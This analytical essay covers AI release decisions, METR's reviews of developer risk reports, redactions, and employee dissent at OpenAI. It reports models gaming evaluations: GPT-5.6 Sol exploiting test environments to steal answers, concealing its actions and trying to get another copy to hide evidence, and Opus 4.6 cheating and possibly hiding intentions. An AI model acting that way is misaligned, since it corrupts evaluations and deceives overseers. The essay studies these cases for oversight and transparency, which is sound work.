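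Or suppose the analyst estimates the whole harm but counts only the tenth of it that would fall on the company. The loss is now $1 billion and the threshold is 20%, so the company would release at the original 5% without testing. It also has much less reason to pay for the stronger test, which is now worth $13 million to it instead of $73 million.

| Test result | Harm counted | Threshold for waiting | Probability that the model is dangerous | Advice |
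|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $10 billion | 2% | 5% | Wait |
| Clean, from a test that catches 80% | $10 billion | 2% | 1.2% | Release |
| Clean, from a test that catches 50% | $10 billion | 2% | 2.8% | Wait |
| Clean, from a test that catches 50% | $4 billion, because 60% would happen anyway | 5% | 2.8% | Release |
| No test | $1 billion, the company's own share | 20% | 5% | Release |

An analyst who made both adjustments would count only $400 million, and the threshold would be 50%. Even an alarm from the stronger test raises the probability only to about 30%, so neither test could stop the release.

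To judge such advice, an outsider needs to know which options the analyst compared, what starting probability the analyst used and why, and how often the test misses dangerous models and flags safe ones. The outsider also needs to know how large the harm would be, what share of it the analyst expects to happen anyway, what would be lost by waiting, and whose losses count. Changing almost any of these can reverse the recommendation. For instance, an analyst who started at 9% instead of 5% would still advise waiting after a clean result from the stronger test.

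Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, including the content of tests that deal with weapons. But a company can publish how often a test misses dangerous models without publishing the questions. If the company is unsure of that rate, outsiders should know that too. The rate has probably been rising, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

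### When the score itself is a judgement

The example takes the test result as given. But when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the result depended heavily on how METR handled cheating.

METR was trying to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long the task would take a human, not how long the model runs. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

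Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a concealed test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts the test. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

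It seems wrong to give a model credit for stealing the answer, because it hasn't shown that it can do the task. But it might still be able to do the task, so counting every theft as a failure may make the model look less capable than it is. Finding a hole in the test environment also takes skill, and that skill matters to anyone worried about models escaping their controls.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when a measurement fails. In the terms of the worked example, METR relied mostly on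 its starting probability, because the test had done little to change it.

METR also had to interpret the model's misbehaviour. The model had cheated and concealed what it was doing, and OpenAI told METR about incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection rather than become safer.

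METR deserves credit for publishing all three estimates. If it had published only the standard one, readers might have concluded simply that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, by Transformer's comparison. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

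### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is what remains after deducting the harm that would happen anyway, as in the worked example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all allow this deduction in the rules described earlier. This was a change for Anthropic. Its original policy, as GovAI describes it, set the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, which was broadly an absolute standard.

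The logic in favour is hard to fault. A choice between two options should depend on the difference between them, and waiting cannot prevent harm that a rival's model will cause anyway. In the example, a company that waited at 2.8% would pay $200 million to avoid about $114 million of expected additional harm. If its customers moved to a less careful rival in the meantime, waiting might increase the total harm.

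The 60% is an estimate that depends on what rivals will release, how good their safeguards will be, and what malicious users would do if this model were unavailable. The company has only partial information about these things, and it benefits from a high estimate. Test results constrain what an analyst can say about the company's own model, but there is usually no similar check on a claim about what would have happened without it.

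The argument can also lead several companies to a result that none of them would choose. Suppose two companies have similar models, each with a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, and assume for simplicity that either both are dangerous or neither is. If the models are dangerous, releasing one does $6 billion of harm and releasing both does $10 billion. Each company would lose $200 million by waiting.

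If one company expects the other to release, its own release adds $4 billion of possible harm, or $180 million of expected harm. This is less than the cost of waiting, so it releases. The other company reasons the same way, and together they create an expected loss of $450 million, although both could have waited for $400 million. If each had expected the other to wait, releasing alone would have created $270 million of expected harm, more than the cost of waiting, and waiting would have been right for both. A correct calculation can therefore justify either outcome, depending on what each company expects the other to do, and if both expect a release, both expectations will come true.

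Once a company releases a model because it adds little to the existing danger, that model becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next one. A series of releases could each pass this test while together raising the total risk well beyond what anyone would have accepted at the start.

Marginal risk still matters, but these objections are good reasons to publish the absolute risk beside it. Mowshowitz understands this to be a key aim of Anthropic's risk reports, which should be candid about overall risk even when a model poses absolute risk but adds little to what rivals have already created. With both figures, readers can see how much of the case for release depends on what the company expects its competitors to do.

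### The value choices inside the numbers

In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff explains why it would be convenient if experts could work out an acceptable level of risk and companies could simply stay below it. Designers would have a clear target, and regulators could resolve the arguments about values once, when they set the standard. Capability thresholds appeal to AI developers for much the same reasons.

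In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that people accept options rather than risks. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what comes with it and what the alternatives are, so no single level can be right for every decision. In the worked example, for instance, the threshold for the same model was 2%, 5% or 20%. They also argued that every method of choosing between risky options involves values, and that the search for an objective method can hide the values that analysts have already built in. They developed the study into the book *Acceptable Risk* in 1981.

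One of the five authors was Ralph Keeney, Raiffa's former doctoral student and co-author, so this was partly a criticism from within the field.

Some value choices come before any calculation. The US National Academies give the example of studies in the 1970s that compared coal with nuclear power but did not consider slowing the growth in energy demand. Each study could have been accurate about both fuels and still have left out the option that some citizens wanted most. An analysis that compares only releasing a model now with releasing it next month has the same limitation. In retirement, Raiffa wrote that he had "completely missed the boat" in his 1968 textbook because he had neglected how to identify the problem, the objectives and the alternatives.

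Other choices concern how to measure the harm. The $10 billion in the worked example might stand for lost money or for deaths, and if it stands for deaths, someone had to decide how many dollars each one counts for. Using expected loss also means treating a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million, which many people would reject if the larger loss meant the collapse of a city's hospitals. Adding everything up also leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

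Howard addressed this last problem in a paper on life-and-death decisions. He argued that people may use his methods to decide which risks to take with their own lives, or may appoint someone else to decide for them. Without that permission, he thought, anyone who imposes a large enough risk on another person is guilty of assault. He proposed that courts should be able to forbid risks above a set limit, unless whoever imposed them could show that they had enough insurance to pay the damages. On this view, an AI developer could not justify a serious risk to the public merely by showing that the expected benefits were larger.

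Defenders of decision analysis can reply that people still make these choices when they refuse to calculate. Raiffa quotes the statistician Jimmy Savage's answer to people who objected to building on uncertain judgements: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." An executive who releases a model on instinct has also assigned a value and a probability to the harm, but no one can see what they were.

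In the collection edited by Howard and Matheson, Patricia Owen and Steven Engle illustrate explicit analysis with a fictional manufacturer that must decide whether to leave asbestos insulation in a factory, repair it or replace it. Its medical staff want to replace it and its managers want to leave it alone, and they have been arguing without addressing each other's arguments. The president's assistant asks each group of specialists for probabilities. Two toxicologists seem to disagree about the danger, but only because they remember a piece of research differently. Once they check it, their estimates match. The calculation shows that the best option depends on how much the company will spend to spare a worker a one-in-a-million chance of death. At less than $1 it should leave the asbestos in place, and at $5 or more it should replace it. Management chooses to replace it.

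An explicit calculation reveals its value choices to anyone allowed to read it, but lawyers may influence what those readers see. The manufacturer's lawyers warn the assistant not to put a dollar value on the workers' health, and that small wording changes in the final report could affect the company's liability. So he has to present the trade-off to management less directly. Owen and Engle drew on several real cases but invented the company, because the possible liability made the actual decisions too sensitive to discuss.

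## What do developers publish, and can outsiders check it?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they test their models, but these documents include much less about how staff interpreted the results and where they disagreed. An outsider can often follow the calculation behind a score and sometimes spot a weak argument, but usually can't tell who made the argument or whether a colleague objected to it.

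### What a reader can learn

Outsiders can learn a lot from a few published figures. OpenAI published two scores for GPT-6 Astra's weapons-knowledge test, one that counted refusals as correct and one that didn't. From these, a reader can work out that the model probably answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. It would have reached OpenAI's warning line if it knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused. Only someone with the questions and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them could check whether it knew that many.

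Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists as misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's decision to give both the absolute and the marginal risk, but finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main dangers.

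Anthropic also publishes some of its mistakes. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (a filter for dangerous content) and raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now score near the top of its best tests.

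Developers publish much less about the people behind these judgements. Anthropic has shown that it can publish more. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with four names on it, along with an internal review signed by two other colleagues. When METR reviewed two of Anthropic's later reports in the spring of 2026, the company gave METR its internal reviews of them as non-public material.

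Developers sometimes mention a failed test without giving the result. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic described a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it before release. Anthropic wrote that it had not got the model to try hard enough for the results to mean much, but it left out the score. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately confirmed that the score was low, then added information to the next version of the report.

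Overruled advice is the hardest information to find because neither company promises to publish it. Published figures occasionally show disagreement among staff. Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.6 that 5 of 16 employees had initially given a worrying answer to a question about the model's abilities. The company wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

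### Scoring the disclosures

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. For each item, they record what the developer disclosed, score the disclosure 1 or 0, and explain the score. They also provide an example of an answer that would earn the point.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, gave Anthropic 3 points on 18 items about training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, gave OpenAI 1 point on the same items, for explaining how websites can opt out of its web crawler. OpenAI also described its data filtering as "rigorous", but the researchers gave it no points for that because it did not say what the filtering involved.

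These items cover data, but they affect how far a reader can trust the safety tests. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score may partly reflect memory. Neither company earned the point for listing every method it uses to process its data. The sample answer for that item includes removing overlap between training and test material.

The index is limited because a company can earn a point for a clear statement that turns out to be wrong. Ratings of safety practice cover more of what matters here but involve more judgement. In July 2025 two nonprofits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, rated the leading developers and found risk management unacceptable at all of them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The same month, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information.

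### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

To find out whether a published analysis is sound, someone has to read it closely and ask for the evidence behind it. METR did this for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its review in May.

Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now.

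Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then directly messaged the five who had given worrying answers. It reported that they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

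METR received material that the public did not see, including the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its own research speed. Anthropic also sent examples of the model's mistakes. From its earlier review, METR already had the text of five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The most basic problem was that the lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", which meant any probability under 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have meant 1% or 49%, and a 49% chance would hardly support a conclusion that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter their own figure.

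METR also doubted that staff could answer the question well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI helps them. The survey's wording may have made the answers even less reliable. Anthropic told respondents at the top that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

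The follow-up could also have made the answers less alarming. People may be less willing to say something alarming in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic chose to follow up with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured these people strongly, but METR had received only summaries of the exchanges.

Two of METR's concerns about the argument would have remained even with a better survey. First, AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and data analysis while humans still chose the research direction. METR argued that this partial automation could still speed up AI progress enormously and create the same dangers as full automation. Second, METR wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, although it thought the assumption was probably right.

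METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. Although the private material helped, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

So Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but it hadn't provided enough evidence to show this. Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer in May, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet. The people making that decision had to rely much more on in-house evidence of the kind that METR found inadequate.

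### What Anthropic changed

The review also found a factual error. One of the five employees never directly answered the crucial question in the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, although it told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

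METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the report as Anthropic first published it and treats the miscounted answer as a significant problem. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to the description of the tool improvements, which had made the survey result seem slightly stronger than it was. The updated version therefore omits both complaints, but METR recommends reading the original.

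Both versions include METR's objections to the survey's design and to the overall argument. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of the survey more accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

This is a fairly good result for outside review, since nobody could have discovered the missing answer from the public report. But the process was slow. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report section nor the review covered.

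Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it did not use that right or ask for any redactions. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so if the review had never appeared, outsiders would at least have known it was missing.

### The sabotage reviews

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the March 2026 review covered Opus 4.6.

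| | Sabotage, October 2025 | Sabotage, March 2026 | Automated research, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk is very low but not negligible | Risk is very low but not negligible | Risk is very low |
| Did METR agree? | Yes | Yes, partly because of weeks of public use without a major incident | Yes, but only with outside evidence |
| METR's view of the argument | Mostly adequate | Several parts weak without more analysis | Inadequate |
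| Main objection | The model might conceal bad intentions without writing them down | Tests may miss misbehaviour, and little evidence limits what the model can do | The staff survey can't rule out dangerous abilities |
| Taken partly on trust | Estimates of computing power used in training | A staff check of training tasks that an automated scan missed | Follow-up conversations with five employees |

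In the October review, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether a model with bad intentions would reveal them somewhere in its written reasoning. Anthropic argued that it probably would. METR replied that a model might learn to leave such thoughts out, especially if training had penalised it for writing them down.

METR therefore asked how much of that pressure there had been. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Had METR not asked for details, Anthropic's first answer would probably have stood.

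METR was less comfortable in March. It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, because the model might recognise a test and behave well during it. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had checked the two models slightly differently. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic relied on the same 16-person survey to show what the model couldn't do.

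Both reports improved under review. METR cut its list of significant problems with the first report from six to three, and it dropped two problems from its list for the second after Anthropic revised the text.

In 2025, METR had to take several of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4 on trust. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into training the model. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, but it could not publish the answers. METR wanted to compare the answers with what employees said in private interviews, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

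In 2026 Anthropic settled some objections in private messages. One concerned its scan of training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check to see whether those looked worse than the rest. This was enough for METR to downgrade the problem to minor. Readers know about the check, but they have to trust Anthropic's description of it and METR's judgement that it was adequate.

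Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious task during normal work. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

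### When the best evidence is secret

METR could also read what Anthropic had redacted from the sabotage reports and say whether it mattered. It considered the nature of the redactions, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected METR's disagreements. The March report had five redactions. METR judged that publishing any of them would do Anthropic some harm and add little to public understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

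That arrangement works well when the confidential information matters little to the argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

By November 2026 METR could no longer say this about Anthropic. It had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could disclose what access it had, that there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's warning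 that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. In August Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR estimated that in October the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

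These two estimates are compatible. They are two months apart, and one is about how much AI helps researchers, while the other is about how fast the models improve for any reason. METR's direct comparison of the two versions is the more serious criticism. Readers with only the public version couldn't make that comparison, and they still can't see most of the evidence behind METR's verdict.

### Which secrets are justified?

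Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could increase the danger by giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

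The roadmap argument has some merit, because faster progress elsewhere could harm the public as well as Anthropic. It can justify withholding the methods that produced the speed-up, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the size of the speed-up or the analysts' confidence, unless those figures would reveal a method. Withholding information on these grounds also becomes more harmful as AI does more of the research, because the evidence about one of the most serious risks is then also the evidence companies most want to keep private.

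An exploitable hole in a company's monitoring is a legitimate secret, like the content of weapons tests, but the number of incidents usually isn't. Anthropic published figures of this kind in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the company's monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its internal AI agents in August, and that a separate system passed about 50 cases a week to humans. With those figures, outsiders can ask whether 50 a week is enough without learning how to evade either system.

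Trade secrets can cover training methods and computing power, and METR accepted most of Anthropic's redactions on these grounds. Sometimes a developer can't prove a claim without revealing a trade secret. Anthropic claimed that human research, rather than help from AI, produced the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic describing its most direct evidence for this as "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

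But companies can use the same justification too freely. Anthropic gave the transparency index nearly the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for item after item, from the size of its training data to the languages in it. METR found that one passage Anthropic had redacted as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a much broader category than intellectual property, because it also includes bad news about a product.

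Security and competition cannot explain why a company would publish a claim without defining it. Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, and that this was consistent with its own experience. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to work out what this meant, which Anthropic could have settled by explaining it. On one reading, Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely, and said that believing it would radically change its expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

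From the public's point of view, legal exposure is the least convincing reason for secrecy. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* explains that published safety policies can help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care, so a company might prefer to write less. This could justify keeping its lawyers' advice private, but hardly a test result or a warning from staff, since that secrecy would protect the company from being held responsible for what it knew. Still, managers who fear that written objections could end up in court may discourage people from writing them down, and then even the board won't see them.

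The best argument for some confidentiality inside the company is that it protects candour. An analyst may soften a draft if the public will read it, or if it will embarrass a colleague. METR had a similar concern about the survey follow-up, since people may answer differently depending on who is asking. Candour is a good reason to protect rough drafts and the names of people who object, but it doesn't justify hiding how many people objected, what their main argument was, or whether executives overruled them. A developer could publish all of that without names, although in a team of three or four people, colleagues would probably guess who had objected.

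## Can employees dissent or speak to outsiders?

An evaluator who thinks the company is making a mistake can take the concern to six main places. Legal protection is weaker for concerns taken outside the company.

| Route | What protects the evaluator | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Company policy, and California law for some serious risks | The manager may want the launch, and controls the evaluator's career |
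| Internal hotline | California requires large developers to offer an anonymous one | In a small team, the subject of the complaint may reveal who made it |
| Board or its safety committee | Perhaps the same California law, if a director counts as someone with authority over the employee | Executives may resent an employee who goes over their heads |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the developer has agreed to allow | The developer may treat the conversation as a leak |
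| Regulator or Congress | California law for some reports to officials; broader federal protection is only a proposal | The evaluator may find out only in court whether the law covered the report |
| Press | Very little in the United States | Dismissal, and possibly a lawsuit for breach of confidence |

Raising concerns internally doesn't guarantee action. OpenAI staff warned senior leaders and the board about lax security for years, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, one of its executives reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work, so the warnings may eventually have had an effect.

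California's law, SB 53, makes the hotline more useful than an ordinary complaint because a manager can't quietly drop a concern that the directors will read about. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the employer must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses.

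The rules on what employees can tell outside assessors are still unsettled. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). OpenAI has stricter terms with Apollo Research, one of the assessors it let in during November 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. So if an employee told Apollo that executives had overruled a warning, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

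### What changed after 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. After a major security incident, he had also sent the board a memo about the risk of espionage, and he says the human resources department gave him an official warning for it, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*.

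The same spring, the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it had voided these terms for all current and former employees in May 2024 (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). In July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise people for going to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked the company for the agreements but had not received them by early August.

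A non-disparagement agreement can stop people from criticising a company even when they use only public information. OpenAI staff have not been bound by such terms, and some have voiced concerns publicly. Mikita Balesni wrote, while working there, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, also at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for slower development with more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies.

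These are opinions, though, and an evaluator who wants to challenge a particular release usually needs unpublished test results to make the case. Confidentiality rules written by the company still cover those results.

Employees who oppose a launch internally can also end up in a dispute over why they were fired. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

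### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident.

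The fullest account of what followed is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide a model's reasoning from humans. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

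On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically.

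A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

### The two accounts

OpenAI maintains that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement of 9 October, printed by Financial Express, OpenAI research leaders responded to a letter the three had published, describing "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter." They added that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters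 private.

OpenAI had good reason to protect its model designs, which are among its most valuable secrets, and self-deleting messages make a leak harder to investigate. The company said that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Its silence about the details doesn't prove bad faith. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is mostly critical of the company but accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little.

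The researchers believe these reasons were a pretext. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He thinks OpenAI actually fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' thinking.

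Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

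On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that Korbak had believed he was following OpenAI's policies during an unprecedented investigation, when the company was still working out some of those policies. They also said their contacts with outsiders had taken place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

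OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. That is encouraging, but agreeing was also the easiest thing for the company to do.

### What remains unestablished

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak later told the Journal that OpenAI had accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". If the third party was Greenblatt, talking to him could have been part of Korbak's job, and using Signal to do so could still have broken a rule.

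OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, shown that any of it reached an outsider, or explained what the further breach of trust was. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company alleged "a pattern of misconduct" but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in his meeting. No public evidence shows who gave The Information its story. The three researchers deny that they did, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site. The deleted messages might have supported or undermined these denials.

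Even with clear proof of a violation, judging the motive would require knowing whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same thing. The company hasn't said how it treated other staff who messaged outsiders on Signal. The timing is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who discuss sensitive safety problems with outsiders are both the most likely to annoy executives and the ones a company would naturally question first about a leak.

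The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But METR was among the assessors that OpenAI signed up in November, although all three researchers considered the terms a retreat from what the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Balesni has also allowed for a more innocent explanation, writing that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

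The dismissals can discourage other employees regardless of the motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, because people can't avoid repeating a violation that nobody has described. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing the rules the letter asked for, without discussing the three individuals.

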